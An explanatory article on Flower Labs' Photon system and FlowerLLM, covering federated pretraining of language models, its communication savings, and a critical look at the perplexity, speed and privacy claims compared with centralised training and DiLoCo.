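# Photon and FlowerLLM, Flower Labs' federated pretraining of language models

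## Why language models were trained in single data centres before 2024

Photon is a software system for training one large language model at several sites connected only by the internet. Flower Labs, a company that develops open-source software for this kind of training, built it with a research group at the University of Cambridge. In March 2024 they announced FlowerLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way. Until then, developers normally kept a whole training run inside one data centre because the processors must exchange large amounts of data during training. Photon builds on earlier research into reducing the amount of data exchanged.

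### What pretraining involves

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the models in the Photon experiments have a vocabulary of 50,368 tokens. The network's output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that start out random and are adjusted during training. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2022) estimates that even a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, costs $32,000 to train for a week on 64 Nvidia V100 processors.

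Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The loss, L, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and the perplexity is e to the power L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/15 would have a perplexity of 15, as if it were guessing among 15 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but two scores are comparable only if they were measured on the same text, split into the same tokens.

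Training proceeds in steps. At each step the processors work through a batch of text, often several hundred passages, and compute the gradient, which holds one number per parameter: how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. They then move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η·g

Here w stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because each batch is a random sample of the data, which gives only a noisy estimate of the true gradient. A larger batch gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

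### Why the processors need fast links

One processor would take too long to process such batches, so developers use data parallelism. Each processor holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own slice of the batch. The processors then average their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. They must average gradients at every step, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so total traffic grows with model size times the number of steps.

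*Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the time one exchange takes when processors pass pieces of the gradient around a ring, the usual and most efficient arrangement: 2S(K − 1)/(KB), where S is the size of the model in bytes, K the number of workers and B the bandwidth, in practice that of the slowest link. For a model of 1.3 billion parameters, the paper lists a schedule of eight workers and 24,800 steps. At two bytes per parameter and 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), each exchange takes about 0.36 seconds, and all the exchanges together take two and a half hours. At 0.8 Gbps, each exchange takes 45 seconds and the total is 13 days. Engineers can hide some of this time by communicating while the processors compute, but no more than the computation itself takes.

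Sani and colleagues put typical links inside a data centre at 100 to 400 Gbps and links between regions at 0.8 to 40 Gbps. Larger models need even more communication, because a model that does not fit in one processor's memory has to be split across several, which then exchange intermediate results during each step. Because every processor waits for all the others, one slow or broken machine can hold up the entire run.

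### Federated averaging

The main way around this came from work on mobile phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). It refers to training a shared model on data that stays on its owners' devices. They expected upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less. Computation on a phone took very little time by comparison, so they had each device do more computation between messages.

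Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, works in rounds. An aggregator, the central server, sends the current weights w to the clients. Client k makes several updates on its own data,

wₖ ← wₖ − η·∇Fₖ(wₖ),

where ∇Fₖ is the gradient of the loss on that client's data, and sends back the result. With K clients, the aggregator forms the new shared model as a weighted average:

w_new = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

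Each n with a subscript is the amount of data that one client holds, and n is the total.

A toy case with a single weight, w, and two clients holding equal amounts of data shows one federated round. For client A, the best value of w is 2 and the gradient is w − 2; for client B, the best value is 6 and the gradient is 3(w − 6). The learning rate is 0.1, and w starts at 0. Two local steps take client A to 0.2 and then 0.38, and client B to 1.8 and then 3.06. The aggregator averages 0.38 and 3.06 to get 1.72. Centralised training, which averages the gradients before every step, would move the weight to 1.0 and then 1.8. The federated round gets nearly as far with one exchange instead of two.

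If clients take T local steps per round, they communicate once where data parallelism communicates T times. Each message is about as large as before, so traffic falls by a factor of T. With 500 local steps, the 13 days of communication in the example above fall to about 38 minutes, provided the model still needs only 24,800 steps.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks is not guaranteed to produce a useful network. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks worked badly when they had started from different random weights. When the networks had started from the same weights, their average did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg starts all clients from the same weights in every round. The team tested it on a next-word predictor of about 5 million parameters, using posts from more than 500,000 social-network users as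 the clients' data. FedAvg reached a given accuracy in 35 rounds, compared with 820 when clients communicated after every gradient computation. In most of the team's experiments, FedAvg reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

### What local steps cost

After its first local step, a client computes gradients at its own copy of the weights, no longer at the shared model it started from, and the clients' copies move apart. In the toy case, centralised training settles at 5, the value that best fits both clients' data together. FedAvg with two local steps per round settles at about 4.91. With hundreds of local steps per round, each client reaches its own optimum, and the average stays at 4 however many rounds follow.

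*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) named this effect client drift and proved that it can make FedAvg slower than ordinary SGD when clients' data differ, even if every client takes part in every round and computes its gradients without sampling noise. Smaller steps reduce the drift but slow the training. The paper's remedy is for each client to correct its steps using an estimate of how far its gradient differs from the average. The effect had already appeared in Google's tests. When most clients held images of only two digits, one FedAvg setting needed 1,000 rounds, compared with 483 for the synchronised baseline.

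Clients with statistically identical data drift too, because they draw different batches, but the drift does less damage. Stich analysed this case in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (2018). Local SGD is the same procedure of separate steps followed by averaging, and averaging after every step makes it identical to ordinary data-parallel SGD. Stich proved that the number of exchanges can be cut by a factor of up to roughly the square root of the total number of steps without slowing the rate of convergence. The proof covers convex problems, whose loss has a single valley. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the number of local steps that would work for language models had to be found by experiment.

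### Saving bandwidth and keeping data in place

FedAvg and local SGD are mathematically the same, as *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024) points out, but people use them for different purposes. A company with two data centres may want only to save bandwidth, and can shuffle its data freely between them. A group of hospitals may have excellent connections but be unable to let patient records leave their premises. Saving bandwidth is little evidence that a method will work on private data, because it can be done with public, evenly mixed data, whereas private collections tend to differ from one another in the way that causes drift.

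Keeping the data in place does not make them secret either. McMahan and colleagues noted that for a simple model of word counts, the update from a phone can reveal exactly which words its owner typed. Updates from large networks are harder to decode, but attacks remain possible. Stronger protection requires other techniques, such as adding noise to the updates or encrypting them so that the server can read only their sum.

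Federated systems also differ in who the clients are. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish cross-device training, on up to ten billion phones or other small devices, from cross-silo training, typically among 2 to 100 organisations or separate data centres. In a given round, 5% or more of the phones drop out, and most phones take part only once. Organisations are nearly always available and can keep their state from one round to the next. Most practical experience is with phones. Google's keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" were early cases, and *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) still describes the best-known production systems as cross-device. A phone can't pretrain a model with billions of parameters, so Photon is cross-silo, with clients that own at least one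 data-centre processor.

### Two earlier results on language models

*Introducing FlowerLLM* (Lane, Sani and Iacob, 2024) compares the model with two earlier works. In the older one, published in 2022, Yuan and colleagues kept the exchange at every step and tried to route it better. Their program divides the model into consecutive groups of layers and the batch into small portions, then searches for the assignment of these pieces to processors that puts the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. This does not change what the processors compute, so it causes no drift or loss of quality.

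"Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments" reports tests of a training system on 64 V100s, with the delays and bandwidths between them set to match measurements from eight cloud regions on three continents, where links between regions ran at 0.3 to 1.3 Gbps. For a model with the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 design, the system ran up to 4.8 times as fast as Megatron, a standard training program built for data centres. It was still 1.7 to 3.5 times slower than standard programs running inside a data centre. "Heterogeneous" in the title describes the network, since the processors were all of one type. The team assumed that no machine ever failed, and measured only speed, stopping each run long before the model was fully trained.

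*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which Google DeepMind published in November 2023, takes a federated approach with two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into updates. Each worker takes 500 local steps with the inner optimiser, AdamW, the standard choice for language models, which scales each parameter's step by a running record of its past gradients. The workers then subtract their new weights from the weights they started with and average the differences. The outer optimiser treats this average as a gradient and applies it with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' movement into the new one. If the outer optimiser is plain SGD with a learning rate of 1, DiLoCo reduces to FedAvg. Plain SGD did poorly as the outer optimiser in DeepMind's tests, but Photon's main experiments went back to simple averaging.

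The main experiment used a model of 150 million parameters and eight workers, each with a different cluster of web text. All the runs in this comparison started from a model that had already completed 24,000 steps of ordinary training.

| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Computation | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, exchange at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
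| DiLoCo, eight workers, exchange every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

With equal computation and time, DiLoCo slightly beat synchronised training while communicating 500 times less. The last row shows that a single worker produced a better model when it spent the same computation on successive updates. Douillard and colleagues list this loss of efficiency among the method's limitations, along with diminishing returns beyond eight workers. Other tests suggested that the method was robust. Starting from random weights raised perplexity by only about 0.1, and perplexity rose by 2.1% when each worker's update had a 50% chance of being lost in any round.

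There was less evidence that DiLoCo worked for larger models. The largest DiLoCo model had 400 million parameters, and the paper compares it only with a single worker that used an eighth of the computation, so only the 150-million-parameter model shows DiLoCo matching synchronised training. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) later modified the method to send data while the processors compute, and *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) studied how DiLoCo behaves as models grow.

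Lane and colleagues marked both earlier works as unable to handle mixed hardware or private data. This is a fair description of DiLoCo's experiments, which used a public corpus and assumed equally fast workers. It is a little unfair to the algorithm, in which each worker reads only its own share of the data and different sites may use different types of processor. Lane and colleagues' claim about size is easier to check. DiLoCo's largest model had less than a third as many parameters as the one Flower Labs announced four months later.

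## The 1.3-billion-parameter model of March 2024

Flower Labs developed FlowerLLM with CaMLSys, a machine-learning systems laboratory at the University of Cambridge. The two teams overlapped. Nicholas Lane, a co-founder of the company, also works at Cambridge, where Lorenzo Sani and Alex Iacob were then PhD students. Flower Labs paid for all the computation, so the evidence about the model comes from people with a stake in it.

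In the announcement, Lane and colleagues wrote that FlowerLLM beat Google DeepMind's previous record "by more than a factor of three". They were comparing model size, which does not measure how well the models predict text. FlowerLLM has 1.3 billion parameters, while the largest DiLoCo model has 400 million. The record holds only for training with infrequent exchanges, since Yuan and colleagues had already run an equally large model with an exchange at every step.

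The announcement also claimed more broadly that federated pretraining could combine isolated processors that developers normally ignore because they are outside a large data centre. It further claimed that the method could use text that its owners will not hand over, such as company and hospital records. Lane and colleagues estimated that such text is far more plentiful than conventional training data. The March run properly tested the first claim but hardly tested the second, because every client trained on public web text.

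### One round of training

Photon's aggregator keeps the shared model and needs only an ordinary server with enough storage, without powerful processors. Each client has at least a few data-centre processors and a store of text for them to read.

The aggregator begins each round by choosing clients at random from those available and sending them the current weights. In the main experiments it chose all of them every time. Each client then checks how its machines are connected. If the links are fast, the machines exchange gradients at every step, as they would in a data centre. If the links are slow, the client divides its text among the machines, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and averages the copies. In either case, the client sends one model back to the aggregator.

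Each client takes 500 steps with AdamW on its own text, saves its progress and sends back its weights. The aggregator subtracts each client's weights from the weights it sent out and averages the differences:

Δ = average of (w − wₖ)

Under plain FedAvg, the new model would simply be w − Δ. FlowerLLM used a variant called FedMom, which adds momentum much as DiLoCo does:

v_new = w − 0.2·Δ

w_new = v_new + 0.9·(v_new − v_old)

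Here v is an intermediate copy of the weights that the aggregator keeps between rounds. In the toy case with one weight, the clients started from 0 and returned 0.38 and 3.06, so Δ is −1.72 and FedAvg moves the weight to 1.72. FedMom first moves it to 0.34 and then, with the momentum term, to 0.65. This first step is smaller than FedAvg's, but if Δ stayed the same in every round, FedMom's movement per round would grow to twice FedAvg's.

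This build-up could make training unstable. In a talk at Imperial College London, *The Future of Large Language Models (and AI) is Federated*, Lane (2024) described cases in which the averaged model "blew up". The team tracked the overall size of the weights after each round and adjusted the aggregator's learning rate when necessary. Sani and colleagues had compared the two rules directly by October 2024, when they revised their paper on the system. Momentum sped up the early rounds but made the weights grow until training diverged, while plain averaging reached the lowest perplexity. They recommended plain averaging from then on.

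### The run and its communication

Eight clients trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for 14 rounds, with each client taking 7,000 steps in total. (The May 2024 version of the paper lists 16 rounds, but 14 fits the 7,000 steps given in the revision.) At each step, each client processed 512 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about a million tokens. The text came from C4, a public corpus of filtered web pages, which the team split among the clients at random. According to Lane, the hardware was 16 Nvidia A100 processors at four locations, with client links of 100 megabits per second. Links inside a data centre are at least a thousand times faster.

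At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 2.6 gigabytes, or 20.8 gigabits, so sending one copy over a 100 Mbps link takes 208 seconds. Sending one copy per round takes about 49 minutes over the 14 rounds, while sending a gradient of the same size after each of the 7,000 steps would take nearly 17 days. The real totals are about twice as large, because the data must travel both to and from the client.

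Training takes about six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per parameter per token, so the eight clients needed about 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to process their combined 58.8 billion tokens. Sixteen A100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take roughly two to three days to do that. Communication would then add only 2% or 3% to the training time, whereas exchanges at every step would have made the same run take weeks. The announcement was therefore right that separate sites can train a model of this size over links too slow for ordinary data parallelism.

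There is less evidence on mixed hardware. Lane's slides list only A100s for this model, while the announcement's table lists 16 "A100/H100" processors (the H100 is the generation after the A100). Sani and colleagues report a mixture of A40s, A100s and H100s in different countries across their experiments as a whole. They also describe the clients in their tests as equally capable, so no client had to wait for a much slower one.

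The announcement and the paper give different training token counts. In the announcement, Lane and colleagues list totals of 11 billion and 5.7 billion tokens for the models in their comparison. They write that a model three times as large as the one in earlier work used the same number of tokens, while a model of similar size to the earlier one used twice as many. This suggests that the 1.3-billion-parameter model used 5.7 billion, though 11 billion is the more prominent number. The paper's figures are 7.35 billion tokens per client and 58.8 billion in total. One client gets through 5.7 billion tokens in about 11 rounds, so the announcement may describe an earlier stage of the run or a different run, but the two documents don't give enough information to confirm either. The paper's figures are more reliable because they follow from its stated batch size and number of steps.

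### Perplexity compared with centralised training

In May 2024 Sani and colleagues published results for models of 75 million, 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on C4 with both federated and centralised training. Centralised training clearly did better at 75 million parameters, but the gap in perplexity narrowed from about 10 points to about 2 as the models grew. They describe the two 1.3-billion-parameter models as "almost identical".

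That description is a little generous. In the team's later experiments, models of this size ended with perplexities in the low twenties, so a gap of 2 points is a difference of nearly 10%. In November 2024, Sani and colleagues reported a comparison that favoured federated training, 20.1 against 23.2, and treated the 3-point gap as a substantial gain.

Larger models also began to benefit from averaging sooner, which surprised the team. In the early rounds, the averaged model was worse than the clients' own models, so perplexity jumped at the start of each round. This phase lasted more than 20 rounds for the 75-million-parameter model and only 4 for the largest. One explanation is that larger networks have more capacity for what the clients learn separately.

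But the models differed in more than size. The largest used batches of 512 passages and the others 256, and each had its own learning-rate schedule. The learning rate was set to fall over 88,000 steps for the 75-million-parameter model and over 24,800 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Four models with different settings are not enough to establish a trend, especially when only one is larger than DiLoCo's.

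The largest run also stopped early, after 7,000 steps, or 28% of the planned schedule, when the learning rate was still above 80% of its peak. Perplexity normally falls further as the learning rate comes down, so both models in the near tie were still some way from fully trained.

### Sequential and parallel tokens

The paper counts training tokens in two ways. Sequential tokens are those a single client reads, one step after another, and parallel tokens are the total for all clients. The centralised run used for comparison had the same number of sequential steps as the federated run and the batch size of one client.

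| 1.3-billion-parameter model | Steps in sequence | Passages read at each step | Tokens in total | Approximate computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised run | 7,000 | 512 | 7.35 billion | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Federated run, eight clients | 7,000 | 8 × 512 = 4,096 | 58.8 billion | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

At any given step, the federated model had therefore used eight times as much text and computation. The two methods performed nearly equally only when counting the steps of one client and ignoring those of the other seven.

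Sani and colleagues had reasons for counting this way. The clients work at the same time, so eight of them take no longer over 500 steps than one does, apart from communication. They start each round from the same weights, and averaging their work acts much like using a larger batch, which reduces noise but does not move the model eight times as far. The learning-rate schedule also follows the sequential steps. In the November paper, Sani and colleagues treat the balance between computation and time as depending only on the number of clients per round and the number of local steps.

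Counting sequential steps is reasonable for a group of universities whose processors would otherwise stand idle. Each member gets a model in the time it would have spent training alone, without paying for the others' computation. The count is misleading for anyone who has to pay for all the processors, or who wants to know whether federated training uses computation as efficiently as a data centre does. A fair test would give the centralised run the same 58.8 billion tokens, either in batches of 4,096 passages over 7,000 steps or in batches of 512 over 56,000 steps.

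DeepMind had tested DiLoCo in all three kinds of comparison. Flower Labs tested FlowerLLM only in the easiest, against a single worker trained for the same number of steps. FlowerLLM roughly matched that baseline, while DiLoCo had clearly outperformed its own. The two results are not directly comparable, because DiLoCo had started from a partly trained model and ran for many more steps, but FlowerLLM's result is clearly the weaker evidence.

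The October revision of the paper adds runs with smaller batches, in which the clients' batches add up to the size of one centralised batch, so the computation at each step is equal. The team used these runs to choose between averaging methods, and plain FedAvg again did best.

### Dissimilar data and absent clients

Splitting C4 at random gives every client nearly the same mixture of text. The team did this to isolate the effect of infrequent averaging, but it also removes most of the client drift that makes federated learning difficult. For a harder test, Sani and colleagues divided The Pile, a public collection, by source into encyclopedia articles, scientific preprints, old books, technology news, medical papers, court opinions, philosophy papers and questions with answers. This split is closer than DeepMind's clusters of web text to the data a medical publisher and a law library would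 have if they trained a model together.

The clients' models disagreed much more at first, and perplexity began very high. After the clients had settled, the shared model's perplexity was comparable to a centrally trained model's. It ended at about 35 for 75 million parameters and 30 for 125 million, compared with about 50 for both sizes on C4. As the team acknowledged, the difference comes mainly from the change of text, so it isn't evidence that variety helped.

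Towards the end of the centralised runs on The Pile, the network's internal signals also grew sharply, which is a common warning sign of failing training. In the federated runs, averaging reduced these signals at the end of each round. Sani and colleagues read this as evidence that federated training is more stable. That may be so, but a better-tuned centralised run might have done better and been harder to match.

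The team tested only the two smaller sizes on The Pile, on the grounds that different kinds of text are harder to reconcile in a small model. If that is right, a 1.3-billion-parameter model should perform at least as well on such text. The C4 results make this plausible, but the announcement offered the larger model as a way to gain access to private data, and nobody had trained that model on dissimilar text. All eight sources are also mostly in English. The team had written software to divide a multilingual corpus by language, but left the study of different languages to future work.

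Another experiment tested clients that take part only occasionally. The team split C4 among 64 clients and had the aggregator choose 4 of them, or 6.25%, in each round. Models of 75 million and 125 million parameters were less steady at first but reached the same perplexity as in the runs with eight permanent clients, with half the computation per round. A federation can therefore train a model even if its members come and go, at least when their data are alike. Because C4 was split randomly, the experiment cannot show how much it would matter if a client with data no other client has, such as the only hospital in the group, dropped out for ten rounds.

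The same experiment is relevant to the eightfold computation. If four clients do as well as eight, the other four added very little to these small models. In that case, extra clients help in the way a larger batch does, a benefit that soon runs out, and doubling the number of processors in a federation is unlikely to double how much the model learns.

### The claim about privacy

Lane and colleagues wrote that the federated approach "when carefully performed" can keep each participant's data private. Photon's design partly supports this, because clients send the aggregator weights and measurements but not their text. However, Photon also allows an organisation with data but no suitable processors to stream its text to a trusted partner, which trains on it and takes part in the federation on behalf of both. For a hospital without its own data-centre hardware, "keeping data local" would therefore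 mean trusting one outside company with its text instead of sharing it with everyone.

Photon also has places to add noise and encryption, but Sani and colleagues describe these protections as optional and report no test of them on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They leave an analysis of the method's strengths and weaknesses for privacy to future work. They also conjecture that federated training makes models less likely to memorise and leak text, because it gives them access to more data. Someone could test this by trying to extract training passages from the two 1.3-billion-parameter models, but the passages would come from C4, which is already public.

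The March run was not unusual in any of this. According to *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025), developers have adopted federated methods for language models mainly to train at larger scale with less communication, and less for privacy. But in May 2025 Sani and colleagues still presented Photon as a way to pool resources "without relinquishing data privacy".

The group did test one of the stronger protections, differential privacy, in WorldLM, a project Lane describes. WorldLM extends Photon to link regional federations with different legal and privacy requirements. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise to limit how much any one record can affect the model. The noise usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The WorldLM models had between 75 million and 250 million parameters, less than a fifth of FlowerLLM's size.

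## The Photon paper and the models of 7 and 13 billion parameters

In November 2024 the group published a full description of Photon, along with new models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Sani and colleagues presented the work in May 2025 at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems. They made stronger claims than they had in spring 2024, reporting that federated training reached lower perplexity than centralised training at every size from 1.3 billion parameters upwards, took 35% less time for the largest model, and converged twice as fast as DiLoCo. The experiments provide good evidence for the saving in communication, but weaker evidence on quality and speed, because the runs they compared differed in more than the method.

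### Photon's components

Photon treats the aggregator, clients and data sources as separate components. Because the text is separate from the processors, a client can blend several streams of it in chosen proportions.

Each client still chooses between standard and federated training according to the speed of its links. In standard training, it uses ordinary data parallelism when one processor can hold all the weights and splits them among several when it can't.

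There are also three ways of combining the clients' updates. The clients can all send their weights to a server, each client can send its weights to every other client, or they can pass pieces around a ring. For K clients, a model of size S and bandwidth B, Sani and colleagues estimate the time per exchange as:

- server: KS/B
- every client to every other: (K − 1)S/B
- ring: 2S(K − 1)/(KB)

With four clients, 10 Gbps links and a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, these times are about 45, 34 and 17 seconds. The ring is fastest, but it fails if one member drops out. A server can continue when members are absent, and it is the only option when members may not send updates to one another. Clients in the large runs exchanged weights only once every 500 steps, so any of the three would add little time to a run lasting days.

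In the billion-parameter runs, clients also restarted their optimiser every round, discarding AdamW's record of past gradients. A client could therefore join or leave without having to catch up, and nobody had to transmit the record, which is twice as large as the weights. But every client had to rebuild the record at the start of each round.

### The 7-billion-parameter model

For the largest model, the aggregator was in England and the four clients were in Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra, each with eight H100 processors. The 3-billion-parameter model used the same sites with half as many processors, and a new 1.3-billion-parameter model used eight clients across all five regions. The team again split C4 among the clients at random.

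The federated 3-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 15.7, compared with 18.2 for centralised training. At 7 billion parameters the perplexities were 13.8 and 16.6, and in the earlier result at 1.3 billion they were 20.1 and 23.2. Federated perplexity was 13% to 17% lower across the three sizes, with the largest percentage reduction at 7 billion. Sani and colleagues attribute the improvement to noise from averaging, which they think steers training towards solutions that work better on new text.

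A simpler explanation is that the federated models had trained on more text. Each client used the same batch size as the entire centralised run, 1,024 passages for the 7-billion-parameter model, so four clients together processed 4,096 passages at each step. The paper gives no token totals for these runs, but they can be estimated by multiplying its hours of computing by its batches per second. The federated run comes to about 11,000 steps per client and 92 billion tokens in all, and the centralised run to about 22,000 steps and 46 billion tokens. Sani and colleagues present those hours as the time each method took to reach the same perplexity, so on their own figures federated training needed twice as much text and arithmetic to get there. At that point the centralised run was a third of the way through its planned schedule, and the federated run a sixth.

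The team also tested the models on standard benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model beat both smaller ones on 11 of 13 benchmarks, as larger models usually do, but the scores were modest. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on many subjects, it got 26.3% right, where guessing would give 25%. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, accuracy fell from 61% to 53% as the models grew. Weak scores are unsurprising for models trained briefly on plain web text. More importantly, the team published no scores for the centralised models, so we can't tell from the benchmarks whether lower perplexity made the federated models more useful.

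### Training time on slow and fast networks

The 35% saving in time is the difference between 95.6 hours for Photon and 147.9 hours for centralised training. Sani and colleagues calculated these totals with a formula that adds computing time to communication time. They assumed that both methods used the same processors and combined updates around a ring whose slowest link ran at 10 Gbps. Centralised training normally runs over much faster links, of 100 to 400 Gbps. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, estimates the effect of a 400 Gbps network by dividing the centralised communication time by 40.

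| Model | Photon: computing | Photon: total at 10 Gbps | Centralised: computing | Centralised: total at 10 Gbps | Centralised: total at 400 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 18.0 h | 18.0 h | 6.5 h | 26.7 h | 7.0 h |
| 3 billion | 25.1 h | 25.2 h | 16.1 h | 56.6 h | 17.1 h |
| 7 billion | 95.5 h | 95.6 h | 50.7 h | 147.9 h | 53.1 h |

In a data centre, communication for the 7-billion-parameter model would fall from 97.2 hours to about 2.4, and centralised training would finish in about 53 hours, much sooner than Photon. The two methods would take equally long at about 22 Gbps. The formula also assumes that processors sit idle while they communicate. If engineers could make all the computing overlap with communication, centralised training would take about 97 hours even at 10 Gbps, hardly longer than Photon.

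The assumption favours centralised training in another way, though, because the slowest link in the team's actual ring, between Quebec and Maharashtra, ran at only 0.8 Gbps. Over that link, centralised training would spend about seven weeks communicating, compared with a little over an hour for Photon. Photon therefore makes good use of processors that are already far apart, but these figures are no reason to split up processors that share a data centre.

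After publication, the team corrected its figures for the share of the processors' peak arithmetic speed that each run achieved. The original table listed an impossible 112% for the federated 1.3-billion-parameter model because the logging software had divided by the peak speed of the older A100 instead of the H100. The corrected figures for the 7-billion-parameter model are 10.5% for centralised training and 7.1% for federated training. Well-tuned training runs often reach 30% to 50%, so the baseline looks poor and seems to have wasted most of its hardware's capacity.

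But the corrected figures conflict with the batches per second that Sani and colleagues used to calculate the hours, which imply that both 7-billion-parameter runs reached about a third of peak speed. At least one set of figures must be wrong, so the erratum is weak evidence against the baseline and a better reason to treat the hours as rough estimates.

### Small batches, high learning rates and DiLoCo

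The claim to beat DiLoCo depends on an unusual combination of small batches and a high learning rate. A smaller batch gives a noisier gradient, so developers normally lower the learning rate. For their 125-million-parameter model, Sani and colleagues gave each client a batch of 32 passages, where the centralised run used 256, and kept a high peak learning rate of 0.0006. They also stretched the learning-rate schedule eightfold, from 5,120 steps to 40,960. Centralised training with such small batches diverged unless they cut the learning rate in proportion. In a federation, averaging the clients' updates cancels some of the noise, so the clients can use small batches with a high learning rate.

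With these settings, Photon reached two target perplexities in about half the time DiLoCo needed, whether there were two, four or eight clients. With four clients, Photon reached a perplexity of 35 in 9,516 seconds, and DiLoCo took 19,033.

The comparison put DiLoCo at a disadvantage. DeepMind had developed it with batches of 512 passages. The team also set DiLoCo's outer learning rate, which controls how far the shared model moves each round, to 0.1. They had tried values up to 0.7, but the higher ones sped up training at first and then made it unstable before it reached the lower perplexity. Google's later study of DiLoCo at different scales, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, found that the best outer learning rate rises with the number of workers and the number of local steps, so 0.1 looks low for such long rounds.

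A low outer rate slows training especially in a short run, because momentum takes time to build up. With four clients, the published times correspond to 20 rounds for Photon and 41 for DiLoCo to reach a perplexity of 42. If the clients' average update stayed the same in every round, DiLoCo at this setting would move the model 19% as far as Photon in the first round and still 89% as far in the twentieth. Some of DiLoCo's delay therefore comes from its slow start. The test shows that plain averaging works better with small batches and these particular settings, which is a much narrower finding than "twice as fast as DiLoCo".

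In the same experiment, going from two clients to eight cut the time Photon took to reach a perplexity of 35 by only 5%. Extra clients helped more when they exchanged weights every 64 steps, but this required more communication.

In the billion-parameter runs, clients used the same batch size, peak learning rate and schedule as centralised training, rather than the small-batch recipe. The recipe therefore can't explain the lower perplexity at 7 billion parameters, whatever its effect on a 125-million-parameter model.

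### Clients that drop out

In ordinary data-parallel training, one failed processor can force the whole run to restart from its last saved copy. Photon's aggregator can instead average whichever updates arrive. Sani and colleagues tested this by training a 125-million-parameter model with eight clients and removing none, one, four or seven of them in every round. Training failed only when seven were removed. With four removed, it took twice as many rounds to process the same text, but the final perplexity was slightly better, probably because training with smaller combined batches uses text more efficiently.

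The team repeated the test with data they called dissimilar, drawn from five collections of web pages, synthetic text, code and mathematics. However, they gave every client the same mix of the five, so losing a client never meant losing a kind of text. In another experiment, with a small model, the clients held different kinds of text. Of the sixteen clients, four had scientific preprints, four had web pages, four had encyclopedia articles and four had books. When only some of them took part in each round, perplexity fluctuated more, training was slower and the final model was worse.

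Google has since tested the same idea at a much larger scale. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let each group of processors train at its own speed while a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. They simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, where some chip breaks down more than once a minute. With eight groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for standard training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure and add chips back later. A 5-billion-parameter model scored about the same on text benchmarks with either method (69.8 and 69.7). This is stronger evidence than Photon's that loosely connected training survives failures, although it comes from a single company with uniform software and its own data.

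In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) removed the central server by having workers exchange updates with randomly chosen peers. They report results competitive with DiLoCo.

### The 13-billion-parameter run

In May 2025 Sani and colleagues described training a model of 13 billion parameters with a new recipe. Four clients trained on 70% web text and 10% each of Python code, mathematics and synthetic text. Each client used a batch of 256 passages, so together they processed about 2 million tokens per step. Over links of about 3 Gbps, Photon processed more than twice as many passages per second as standard data-parallel training.

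That throughput is plausible, since standard training over a 3 Gbps connection would spend most of its time waiting, but it doesn't measure how much the model learns from each passage. The team wrote that the 13-billion-parameter model had also reached lower perplexity than a centralised counterpart, but published no figures for this, only a curve covering the first 16 rounds of the federated run. They promised to publish the complete recipe and benchmark results as training progressed. Flower Labs' list of its papers, *Leading Decentralized LLM Research*, includes none about this model, and it is unclear whether the company finished the run or released the weights.

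The new recipe also had clients average their optimisers' records along with their weights, which the 7-billion-parameter run had not done, and perplexity now dropped at the end of each round instead of jumping. *DES-LOC* (Iacob, Sani and colleagues, 2025) explains the change. Restarting the optimiser causes spikes in the loss, while letting each client keep its own records fills them with noise from small batches. Averaging the weights and both of the optimiser's records solves both problems but triples the traffic. Iacob and colleagues found that frequent averaging matters much more for the weights than for the records, so clients can exchange the records less often. In the team's largest test, clients averaged the weights every 256 steps, the faster-changing record every 768 and the slower one every 1,536, which halved the traffic compared with averaging all three every 256 steps.

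### Comparisons with equal amounts of text

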